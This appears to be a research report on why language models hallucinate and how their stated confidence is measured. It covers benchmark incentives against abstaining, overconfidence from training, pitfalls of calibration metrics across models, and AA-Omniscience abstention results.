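Tests that work this way are rare. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for abstaining, including the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark replies to real users' requests out of ten. A reply that doesn't help solve the problem is supposed to get 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations 5 or 6, so "I don't know" can score lower than a reply that contains falsehoods. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026)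 reports the same lack of credit in four older tests. It adds that even a blind guess has a positive expected score on multiple-choice questions, whereas guessing in free text raises the expected score only if the model has some chance of being right.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied the paper, illustrates the problem with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but a penalty of just 0.05 points for each error would reverse the order. With a penalty of 1, both would score below zero, which is the score of a model that declined every question.

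These are different models, so the comparison can't show how either would have scored if it had guessed more or less often. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by the same authors, tests this by running both models on SimpleQA twice, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction to make a best guess because only right answers would count.

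| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Once both models were guessing, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. The table also shows roughly how well it had chosen which questions to decline. Without the instruction, it answered about 37 of every 100 questions and got 43% of those right. With the instruction, it answered about 62 more but got only 6 of them (9%) right. It had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong, and ordinary grading counted this against it.

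### How the scores reach the model

Developers use test scores to choose between training data, methods and versions of a model, so they may choose a version that guesses more. This effect is indirect, and OpenAI acknowledges in its article that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. A test run after training can't change the model. But reinforcement learning can use the same grading during training. The model attempts a problem many times, and an algorithm makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely.

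Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The model declines a question with probability $a$ and, when it answers, is right with probability $p$. Its expected reward $J$, and the effect of declining more often, are

$$J=(1-a)\,p,\qquad \frac{dJ}{da}=-p.$$

When the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, training reduces abstention whenever the model has any chance of being right, and the pressure to guess grows with that chance. A more capable model gains more by guessing because more of its guesses succeed. If errors were penalized, training would discourage guessing when the chance of being right was below the threshold $t$ and encourage it above $t$. The correct-or-not reward also does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so training does not make that confidence accurate unless the developer also rewards accurate confidence.

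*The Missing "I Don't Know"* links this incentive to an experiment in which reinforcement learning on school mathematics made a model hallucinate more when it used software tools. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, described the reward as "You got this right, have a cookie" on a podcast quoted by IBM Think.

OpenAI's article gives another reason not to expect more capable models to know their own limits. A small model that knows no Māori can decline every question in the language, but a model that knows some Māori has to work out which questions it can answer. Greater knowledge can make it harder for a model to identify the questions it can't answer, even though there are fewer of them.

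The best-known evidence that post-training affects calibration is a pair of charts from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which Kalai and Vempala reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the model gave to options A to D closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but matched it much less well afterwards. Kalai and Vempala add that post-training reduced hallucinations, so on this evidence worse calibration did not lead to more of them. The charts cover one old model and don't separate the effect of rewarding correct answers from that of rewarding answers people like.

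Training on human preferences often relies on a reward model, a separate network that learns to predict which of two replies people would choose. If people tend to choose confident, complete replies, the reward model will favor such replies whether or not they are true. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists reward models, benchmarks and leaderboards as sources of pressure against abstaining. WildBench's instructions to its judge show how such a preference can arise unintentionally. Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration worsened after preference training, which is consistent with this explanation, but abandoning log loss could have caused the decline without any preference for confident wording.

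Training for better reasoning does not always lead to more guessing. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that its early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI suggested that they might be using their reasoning to recognize when they didn't know an answer. Of the later reasoning models, o4-mini almost never declined, and GPT-5-thinking-mini declined half the time. Since these reasoning models all reason before they answer, the difference must come from details of their training that OpenAI's figures don't show.

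### A teacher that has seen the solution

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) traces overconfidence to another kind of post-training, on-policy distillation. In the version it studies, one model acts as both student and teacher. The student receives only a question, while the teacher also receives help, such as a worked solution or feedback on earlier attempts. The student writes an answer and ends it with a stated confidence. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the teacher has the solution, it assigns high probability to a stated confidence close to 100%, and the student learns to write that number without having the evidence that supports it.

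Three propositions make this precise. Let $\mu(x)$ be the student's chance of answering question $x$ correctly, and $\mu_T(x,z)$ the teacher's chance when it also has help $z$. The first proposition concerns the information gap. If the help carries any information about whether the answer will be right, no rule based on the question alone can reproduce the teacher's confidence. The best estimate is the student's own success rate, which leaves an error of

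$$\min_g\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mu_T(X,Z)-g(X))^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(\mu_T(X,Z)\mid X)\bigr]>0.$$

Suppose the student gets a question right 40% of the time. If the help showed the teacher whether each answer was right, the teacher would be certain each time, but its average confidence would be 40%. A student that learned this average would be well calibrated.

In practice, developers choose help that leads to success, which produces what Zhang and colleagues call optimism bias. They prove that if the help raises the chance of success on some questions and lowers it on none, the teacher's average confidence exceeds the student's success rate. In the example, the teacher would be close to 100% confident every time, and the student would copy that number.

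The remaining proposition is about entropy, a measure of how varied the possible responses are. Writing $A$ for the reasoning and answer, and $I$ for the information that the help gives about them,

$$H(A\mid X,Z)=H(A\mid X)-I(A;Z\mid X).$$

The teacher model is given the solution, which rules out alternatives, so its responses vary less than the student's. Training the student to imitate those responses narrows the range of answers it gives.

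This training measures distance with reverse KL divergence, which can exaggerate the effect. It penalizes the student heavily for putting probability on anything to which the teacher gives a low probability. For example, a teacher might write either "high" or "low", give its choice a 99% probability each time, and favor "high" on 80% of occasions. Log loss would lead the student to write "high" about 79% of the time. Reverse KL averages the logarithms of the teacher's probabilities, which would raise that figure to about 94%.

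The propositions show that the teacher's confidence is too high for the student as it was before training. Training also makes the student more accurate, so the propositions don't show that it will end up more overconfident than it began. The proof also doesn't show that less varied answers come with higher stated confidence, though that link is plausible.

### Replacing the confidence target

To test their diagnosis, Zhang and colleagues kept the teacher's reasoning and changed only the confidence. They had the student attempt each question several times, usually eight, and calculated the share of correct attempts. They then replaced both the student's stated confidence and the confidence in the teacher's help with this number. If six of eight attempts were correct, both became 75%. They then trained the student as before.

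The table gives results for two small open models on science questions and on choosing software tools. Each cell shows the value before training, after ordinary distillation from worked demonstrations, and after distillation with the new confidence target.

| | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 31.0 → 49.1 → 50.0 | 0.897 → 0.972 → 0.382 | 0.587 → 0.486 → 0.266 |
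| Qwen3-8B, tools | 64.7 → 67.6 → 70.6 | 0.971 → 0.996 → 0.699 | 0.324 → 0.321 → 0.228 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 33.8 → 45.2 → 44.8 | 0.831 → 0.882 → 0.529 | 0.492 → 0.429 → 0.176 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 54.4 → 67.6 → 72.1 | 0.911 → 0.981 → 0.891 | 0.367 → 0.304 → 0.177 |

Changing the target reduced ECE in every case, and accuracy either barely changed or improved. Discrimination also improved. Zhang and colleagues measured it as the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer had strictly higher confidence. For Qwen3-8B on tools, ordinary distillation cut this share from 0.396 to 0.085, and the new target raised it to 0.555. Unlike AUROC, this measure counts ties as zero, so the drop probably came largely from the model giving almost every answer the same confidence.

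This is good evidence that the copied number contributes to overconfidence, but it can't be the original source, because both models were already overconfident by 32 to 59 points before this distillation began. Training a model's stated confidence on its real success rate might help regardless of what made it overconfident.

The correction was also imperfect. Qwen3-8B became underconfident on science questions, stating 38% confidence on average while answering half of them correctly. On tools, its average confidence was within a point of its accuracy, but an ECE of 0.228 means that large overconfident and underconfident errors cancelled out. The model remained overconfident when its training targets were estimated from four or fewer attempts. With one attempt, the target can only be 0% or 100%, and reverse KL tends to favor the more common extreme over a value in between.

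Some of the benefit carried over to a new task. After training on tools, Qwen3-8B had an expected calibration error of 0.358 on chemistry, compared with 0.599 after ordinary distillation. The gain was small when the model was trained on chemistry and tested on tools, with an error of 0.307 compared with 0.329. It still stated 95% confidence in its tool choices on average but was right about 65% of the time.

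### A scaling law of miscalibration?

Zhang and colleagues draw a wider conclusion, which they call a "scaling law of miscalibration", that greater capability does not cure overconfidence and ordinary distillation makes it worse. Their own results contradict the claim about distillation. After distillation, Qwen3-8B's mean confidence on science rose by 7.5 points, but its accuracy rose by 18.1, so the overconfidence gap shrank from 58.7 points to 48.1. ECE fell too. Mean confidence rose and the gap narrowed in all eight of their comparisons, which cover two models, two tasks and two methods of distillation.

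They also tried GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and it too lowered both models' ECE on both tasks. On science, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell from 0.587 to 0.169 as its accuracy rose from 31.0% to 74.5%. If rewarding correct answers made these models more confident, their accuracy still rose enough to reduce their calibration error.

Their test of 12 leading models on chemistry questions supports the law no better. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, at 83.8%, and had the lowest ECE, 0.027. MiniMax-M2.5 was the least accurate, at 47.6%, and had the highest ECE, 0.498. Ranking the models from most to least accurate gives almost the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest ECE, with a rank correlation of 0.95. GPT-5.2 was even slightly underconfident on average.

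But, as with the small models discussed earlier, ECE can fall just because accuracy rises while confidence stays the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 57.6% of the time with a mean confidence of 1.000, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 71.9% of the time with a mean confidence of 0.997. The newer model's ECE was lower (0.278 against 0.424) although its confidence was almost the same. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern after applying ordinary distillation to Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, whose mean confidence stayed close to 100% at every size.

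The data therefore support the weaker claim that some models, but not all, stay almost certain however accurate they become. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were both right about 63% of the time, but GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.106 and Flash-Lite's was 0.360. The difference comes from something other than accuracy, most likely how each company trains its models.

### Objections to the incentive argument

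Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the idea that hallucination is a problem of incentives. They argue that current language models cannot choose to withhold an answer, because their networks must always produce another token, and that their probabilities reflect patterns in text and contain no information about what the models know. In their view, rewarding abstention would only teach a model the kinds of context in which "I don't know" usually appears, and the remedy has to come from outside the model. They report that their own system, which checks claims against a structured body of facts and blocks those that fail, prevented every false answer in their tests.

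The first part of this objection is weak, because "I don't know" is also a series of tokens. The second is weak too, because models don't decline questions more or less at random. GPT-5-mini was right far more often on the questions it chose to answer than on those it answered only when instructed to. The incentive argument requires only a signal that a reward can strengthen, whether that signal counts as knowledge or as a statistical pattern. An outside check is useful where there is a reliable body of facts, but it can confirm only what those facts cover.

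It is harder to explain why models ranked on the same leaderboards behave so differently. OpenAI released both o4-mini and the far more cautious GPT-5-thinking-mini, so accuracy scores evidently don't prevent a developer from training a cautious model. This is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' claim that such scores discourage developers from adopting remedies that already work.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested the claim that accuracy scores reward guessing by applying a simple remedy to four leading models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and if not, it declined to answer. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer who looked only at accuracy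 would reject the remedy. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the remedy raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.21. The experiment shows which choice each score favors, but it can't show that developers choose on that basis, or that they would build better models if the leaderboards changed.

The same experiment suggests that changing the instructions would not be enough. When the questions stated the scoring rule, all four models declined more often as the stakes rose, but without the remedy they all still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A model scores below zero at a penalty of 3 only if fewer than 75% of the answers it gives are right, yet the instructions told it to answer only when it was more than 75% confident. The models therefore overestimated their chances of being right. The scores alone can't show whether this happened because nobody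 had trained them under such rules or because they are too poor at telling which of their answers are right.

Vempala told IBM Think that developers could penalize "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction while training the base model. But he said that researchers don't fully understand why plain next-token prediction works so well, and that the change might make the model worse overall.

Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, objected that a model which answers "I don't know" to everything is not very useful. The penalty formula partly answers this objection, because such a model scores zero and any model whose answers are accurate well above the threshold scores higher. But someone has to choose the threshold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state one, and that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for an elevator. Their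 scoring also treats every reply as right, wrong or an abstention, so it has no category for a hedged answer such as "probably September, but check".

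## The case that calibration scores mislead across models

Much of the evidence on whether calibration improves with capability consists of calibration scores, which change with accuracy even when a model's confidence does not. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer and gets 60% of a test's questions right has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30. If its successor also states 90% every time but gets 85% right, ECE falls to 0.05. The successor is still no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, since both models have an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level.

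For a model with constant confidence $q$ and accuracy $a$,

$$\text{ECE}=|a-q|,\qquad \text{Brier}=q^2+a(1-2q).$$

The Brier score improves too, from 0.33 to 0.13. The successor's scores change with the difficulty of the test, even though its behaviour stays the same. On a harder test, where it is right only 40% of the time, its ECE is 0.50 and its Brier score is 0.49. On a very easy test, where it is right 99% of the time, its ECE is 0.09, which is worse than at 85% accuracy because the model is now underconfident.

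Real models vary their confidence, but the problem remains. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider models that differ only in how often they are right. Their confidence averages $\mu_1$ on right answers and $\mu_0$ on wrong ones, with the same spread around each average. As long as the models are overconfident in every bin,

$$\text{ECE}=\mu_0-a\,(1-\mu_1+\mu_0).$$

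If average confidence stays at 95% on right answers and 85% on wrong ones, each extra point of accuracy lowers the ECE by 0.9 points. This is a limiting case, since no two real models differ only in accuracy. But when Yang and colleagues made 40 comparisons between a stronger and a weaker model, larger leads in accuracy tended to come with larger advantages in ECE, meaning lower error (the correlation had an absolute value of 0.67).

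### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Yang and colleagues tried three ways to take accuracy out of the comparison:

- Same outcomes: keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Their accuracy on these is identical. This typically kept 78% of the questions.
- Reweighting: count the stronger model's wrong answers more heavily, and its right answers less, until its accuracy matches the weaker model's. To go from accuracy $a_A$ to $a_B$, each right answer counts $a_B/a_A$ times and each wrong one $(1-a_B)/(1-a_A)$ times. For the model that always says 90%, going from 85% back to 60% returns its ECE to 0.30.
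- Shared answers: have both models rate the same pool of answers, which includes one written by each.

The study compared large and small versions of open models, and the same models with and without extended reasoning ("thinking"). The table shows how much lower the ECE of the larger or thinking model was, in hundredths, when the models stated their confidence as a number. A negative figure means its ECE was higher. FreshQA and TriviaQA contain factual questions, and the MMLU-Pro questions are multiple-choice and cover science.

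| Comparison | Test | Unadjusted | Same outcomes | Reweighted | Shared answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72B over 7B | FreshQA | 11.0 | −1.5 | −1.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B over 7B | TriviaQA | 12.2 | −0.6 | −7.2 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B over 7B | MMLU-Pro | 21.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B over 8B | FreshQA | 17.9 | −3.9 | −4.7 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B over 8B | TriviaQA | 11.0 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
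| Llama 3.1, 70B over 8B | MMLU-Pro | 28.8 | 15.3 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking over not | FreshQA | 14.3 | −3.6 | −4.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking over not | TriviaQA | 11.4 | −0.6 | −2.3 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking over not | MMLU-Pro | 12.5 | −1.3 | −0.9 | 2.8 |

Most of the leads disappear once the models are equally accurate on their own answers. The larger Llama model, however, kept a lead of 15 to 17 points on MMLU-Pro and 8 to 13 points on two other reasoning tests, so accuracy doesn't fully explain its advantage there. Qwen3-8B also kept an advantage from thinking on the two factual tests when Yang and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among ten answers. On TriviaQA, that lead was 4.4 points before adjustment, 4.5 on questions with the same outcome and 7.2 after reweighting, though it reversed when the models rated shared answers.

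The leads in the last column of the table are harder to interpret. Having the models rate the same answers removes differences in what they wrote, but a model that knows more facts will still spot more false answers. The results for a third family, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, don't settle whether size helped, because the adjusted scores in the published tables don't match the two sizes to each other. Each size has the same adjusted scores as in a separate comparison of low and high reasoning effort.

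Yang and colleagues emphasize that at least one of the three adjustments reversed the ECE ranking in 86 of 120 combinations of models, test and confidence measure. But some of these reversals were between nearly tied models. When they required both the original lead and the reversed one to be statistically distinguishable from zero, the count fell to 31, or 26% of the combinations. Their data are good evidence that accuracy accounts for many calibration leads, but much weaker evidence that the less accurate model is usually better calibrated.

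Reweighting also introduces a bias. Model C from the earlier example is right on 60 questions out of 100 and perfectly calibrated at both of its confidence levels. To compare it with a model that is right on only 30, each of C's right answers would count half and each wrong one 1.75 times. Its 90% answers would then be right 72% of the time and its 15% answers 5% of the time, giving it an ECE of 0.13 despite its perfect calibration. The weaker model keeps its original weights, so its ECE doesn't change. Keeping only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong instead discards those that just one model can answer, which Kadavath and colleagues used to test whether a model has information about its own knowledge.

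AUROC avoids the problem with reweighting because it compares confidence in right answers with confidence in wrong ones, so it doesn't change when the proportion of each does. By this measure, greater accuracy does not always come with better self-knowledge. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) used the probabilities of answer tokens as the confidence of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, Gemma-2 had the highest accuracy (63%) and the lowest AUROC (0.76), while a Llama 3 base model had the lowest accuracy (48%) and the highest AUROC (0.85). On a second set of questions, the models' ranking by accuracy did not correlate with their ranking by how much their confidence revealed about correctness.

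Four models are too few to establish a trend, and earlier versions of the study show how grading errors can distort the results. Those versions reported a perfect inverse relationship between accuracy and the informativeness of confidence. Cacioli then found that the automatic grader had rejected many right answers because they appeared inside longer sentences, including 53% of one model's right answers. Correcting this raised Mistral's accuracy by 13 points, and its confidence fell from the most informative of the four to the third most informative.

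### Difficulty and the hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues' study of 11 models, whose analysis they fixed in advance, shows how accuracy affects ECE. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B had similar confidence, 97% and 90%. But Gemini was right 97% of the time and Llama only 38%, so their ECEs were 0.04 and 0.52. On easier reading questions, OpenAI's o3 was right 98% of the time but only 76% confident, for an ECE of 0.22. The much weaker Llama 3.1 8B had a lower ECE, 0.12, because its confidence happened to be close to its accuracy of 84%.

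Logic puzzles and reading questions differ in more than difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, the test in which models guess a person's age at death. The model learns an American's sex and an age that the person has reached. It guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US government mortality tables give the true chance. For a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$, a guess $k$ with margin $r$ scores

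$$P(k-r\leq Y\leq k+r\mid Y\geq a,\,s),$$

where $Y$ is the age at death. The best possible guess sets a ceiling on this score, and difficulty is 1 minus the ceiling, so nobody has to judge how hard a question is. As mentioned earlier, the models were overconfident when the margin was one year and underconfident when it was twenty. To put a number on this hard-easy effect, Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rises as difficulty does. If a model guesses well but never changes its confidence, this slope is about 1, and if its confidence follows the true chance, the slope is 0. Claude Haiku 3's slope was 0.996, which makes it almost a real case of the model that always says 90%. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.053.

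The five models sold as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, while the six chat models averaged 0.150. Their average accuracies were almost equal, at 54.2% and 52.8%, with an average ceiling of 56.8%. A 1.4-point difference in accuracy could change the ECE of a constant-confidence model by at most 0.014, so it can't explain the 0.113 difference in ECE.

This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' results, which show that accuracy explains many leads but not all. Yang and colleagues also made a different comparison, switching thinking on and off in the same model, while Michael and colleagues compared models from different companies and of different sizes and ages. All 11 models were instructed to reason before answering LifeEval questions, so the chat models also reasoned, though less extensively.

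Some of the reasoning models also seem to have memorized the mortality tables. A language model acting as a judge found strong signs of this in 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of o3's, but in none of GPT-4o's. Removing every answer with even weak signs of memorization leaves 45 or fewer questions for each of those three reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o allow a cleaner comparison because they keep 692 and 706 questions. On its remaining questions, Claude scored 54.3% with an ECE of 0.037, while GPT-4o scored 54.5% with an ECE of 0.084. Higher accuracy therefore does not explain Claude's lower ECE, and neither, as far as the judge could detect, does memorization.

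Even when two models are about equally accurate, better calibration in one may not mean better self-knowledge. Almost any model can guess that a 25-year-old will die at about 80, so accuracy scores on such questions are nearly equal. But estimating the chance that the guess is within five years requires a calculation about how long people live, which is a fact about the world rather than about the model. A model that is better at statistics can state a better probability without being better at recognizing that it has forgotten a name.

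In another test, the models rated the same supplied answers, 52% of which were correct, so they all had the same accuracy. Their ECEs ranged from 0.02 for o3 to 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both count as reasoning models, so neither accuracy nor that label explains the difference.

### Confidence in one answer and in many

A model that chooses its words partly at random can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so the chance that a particular answer is right can differ from the chance that the model gets the question right. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes response calibration from capability calibration. Response calibration is the match between confidence and the correctness of one answer. Capability calibration is the match between confidence and $\mu$, the share of attempts that would be right if the model answered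 the same question many times. Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) measure concerns a single answer, while their P(IK) measure concerns $\mu$.

If a model states confidence $s$ before answering, its expected Brier score on a question is $(s-\mu)^2+\mu(1-\mu)$, by the identity given earlier. The first term is the error in capability calibration. The second comes from the randomness of the model's answers, and no choice of $s$ can remove it.

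Marking one answer per question can hide a large difference between models. Suppose one model always gets the same 60 questions out of 100 right and always fails the other 40, while another has a 60% chance on every question. If both state 60% confidence on every question, both have an expected Brier score of 0.24. The second model's mean squared error against $\mu$, its chance of answering each question correctly, is zero because that chance is always 60%. The first model's error is 0.24 because its chance is always either 0% or 100%.

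Yang, Wu and colleagues estimated $\mu$ by having three open models answer each question 100 times. On TriviaQA, the error in stated confidence was 0.120 for gpt-oss-20b, 0.246 for Qwen3-8B and 0.272 for Olmo-3-7B. Random numbers would have scored almost the same as Olmo's estimates. The researchers then used training questions to convert each model's stated numbers into more realistic ones. The errors fell to 0.081, 0.166 and 0.184, but the order stayed the same, so gpt-oss-20b's lead did not come only from stating lower numbers.

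The choice of target matters in practice. A developer may want to know whether a model would solve a mathematics problem at least once in 64 attempts. For Qwen3-8B, predictions based on whether one attempt succeeded had a mean squared error of 0.154. Predictions from a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, which needed no attempt, had an error of 0.013.

### Bins, prompts and the choice of questions

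ECE also depends on how the tester groups the answers into bins. In wide bins, overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel out. Narrow bins hold few answers, so chance differences count as error. When Ghosh and colleagues used ten bins, stated confidence scored almost the same as a classifier that used the model's internals, but with fifteen bins, stated confidence scored clearly better. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), a study of image classifiers, found that bin size could reverse the relationship between accuracy and calibration, especially among models with very different accuracies.

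Language models add to the difficulty by mostly reporting the same few confidence values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that each of six models gave its three most common values in 78% to 92% of its answers, which leaves most bins nearly empty. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a confidence of exactly 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those.

Asking for a number from 0 to 20 instead made the models' confidence more informative. Dai and Wang measured this with the M-ratio, which compares how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well the model performs the task. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so changing the scale mattered less than the difference between the models. The M-ratio is meant to remove the effect of task performance, but *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of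 AI* (2026) notes that recent work has disputed whether it fully does so.

Prompts can affect confidence taken from token probabilities much more than bins do. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer, its stated confidence and the grading fixed, and changed only the text before the answer. They measured the answer's token probability once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had asked for an answer and a confidence. Average token confidence was 15% in the first case and 73% in the second, and its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, so which signal looked better depended on the prompt. The signal with the better ECE also changed with the prompt in 8 of 20 combinations of model and test.

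Accuracy affected these results too. The longer prompt gave the better ECE in 8 of the 10 combinations where the model was right more than half the time, and in none where it was right less than half the time. A prompt that raises confidence to 73% improves ECE when the model's accuracy is high and worsens it when accuracy is low. Changing the prompt moved the gap between the signals by 0.287 on average, while changing how ECE was calculated moved it by at most 0.027.

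Stated confidence seems less sensitive to wording. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence in two ways on 100 questions, and the two sets of numbers correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found stated confidence fairly stable when the prompt changed, though less so in models with up to 32 billion parameters. But a prompt that took 20 points off every number would still change the ECE, even though the correlation would be perfect. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), for example, found that asking a small Gemma model to reason step by step lowered its ECE on three sets of questions about cause and effect without consistently raising its AUROC.

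The choice of questions can also favour newer models. Imagine 1,000 questions on which a model is 70% confident and gets 700 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if a test maker keeps only the 300 questions it got wrong, it will score zero on them with 70% confidence. A second model with the same ability, the same calibration and unrelated errors would get about 210 of the 300 right and still look perfectly calibrated. Real models share many errors, so the second model would also look overconfident, but less so. Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that leading models of the time answered correctly, which puts those models at a disadvantage against later ones. Dropping questions that have become too easy, as Artificial Analysis did with AA-Omniscience, tends to make every model look more overconfident than on the full set.

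### Comparisons that survive

*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends reporting accuracy and a measure based on a proper scoring rule alongside any calibration error. Readers can then often check whether accuracy explains a difference between models' scores. In Dai and Wang's tests, GPT-5.2 was right 81% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78%, a gap too small to explain the differences in their ECEs (0.08 and 0.15) and AUROCs (0.88 and 0.79). Accuracy also can't explain the large gap in calibration error between the two models with equal accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam.

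A comparison is also convincing when both models are overconfident and the less accurate one is better calibrated, because lower accuracy by itself would make an overconfident model's calibration worse. Yoon and colleagues found this with GLM-4, whose reasoning version was less accurate but better calibrated than its non-reasoning version, though both were overconfident.

Other improvements in calibration come only partly from higher accuracy. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy at matching writing samples to their authors rose by 38 points and the overconfidence gap shrank by 59. Average confidence must therefore have fallen by 21 points, from 85% to 64%. If the newer model had kept the older one's confidence, its gap would have been 22 points instead of 1. About two thirds of the improvement came from higher accuracy and the rest from lower confidence. These averages don't show whether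 confidence fell most on the questions the newer model got wrong.

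## Do more capable models decline more of the questions they cannot answer?

A model that can tell its weak answers from its strong ones should decline to give more of the weak ones when a test allows it. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), an early study, found the opposite trend in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Older models often avoided questions, while newer ones, which were larger and had more post-training, avoided fewer and much more often gave plausible but wrong answers. On hard questions, people checking the answers frequently missed the errors.

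Those models are long out of date, and a model that avoids a question may have misunderstood it. AA-Omniscience, the factual test that opened this report, is a more direct measure because its instructions explicitly allow models to decline. Artificial Analysis has run it on nearly every leading model since November 2025.

### How the test works

The first version of *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded the easy and ambiguous ones. The models have no search tools. They are told to give only the answer, and that if they don't know or need more context, saying so is better than giving a wrong answer.

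Another language model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of each, and $N$ is their total,

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{N},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a},\qquad \text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{N}.$$

If accuracy $A$ and hallucination rate $H$ are written as fractions, the share of all questions that a model gets wrong is $H(1-A)$, and its net score is $100\,[A-H(1-A)]$. Any two of accuracy, hallucination rate and net score therefore determine the third.

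The net score subtracts one point for each error, so by the penalty formula given earlier, a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. The prompt doesn't state this threshold, so a model that is 70% sure could reasonably read the instruction as a reason to decline, which would lower its expected score. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from how they interpret the instruction.

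The grading rules also affect which replies count as declining. In one example given to the grader, a model is asked who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. It replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, but the grader is told to mark the reply as not attempted. Yona and colleagues would prefer a hedged answer like this to no answer, but here it gets no credit. In another example, "1.5" is marked wrong because the software version was 1.5.0, though that mistake hardly shows a lack of self-knowledge.

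The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns more and makes no new errors. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 20. Its rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it used to decline, it has 70 right, 20 wrong and 10 declined, and its rate is 67%. The number of wrong answers per 100 questions stays at 20, so the comparisons below use that number alongside the rate.

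### The first results

Only three of the first 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions, a measure called the hallucination rate. Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5 got about 49 wrong and Haiku about 22.

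Haiku declined far more often than GPT-5, but the answers it gave were no more reliable. Excluding partial answers, Haiku was right on 42% of the questions it answered and GPT-5 on 44%. Haiku declined most of the questions it couldn't answer because it declined most questions overall. It did show some skill at choosing what to answer, since it nearly matched GPT-5's reliability despite being able to answer far fewer questions correctly.

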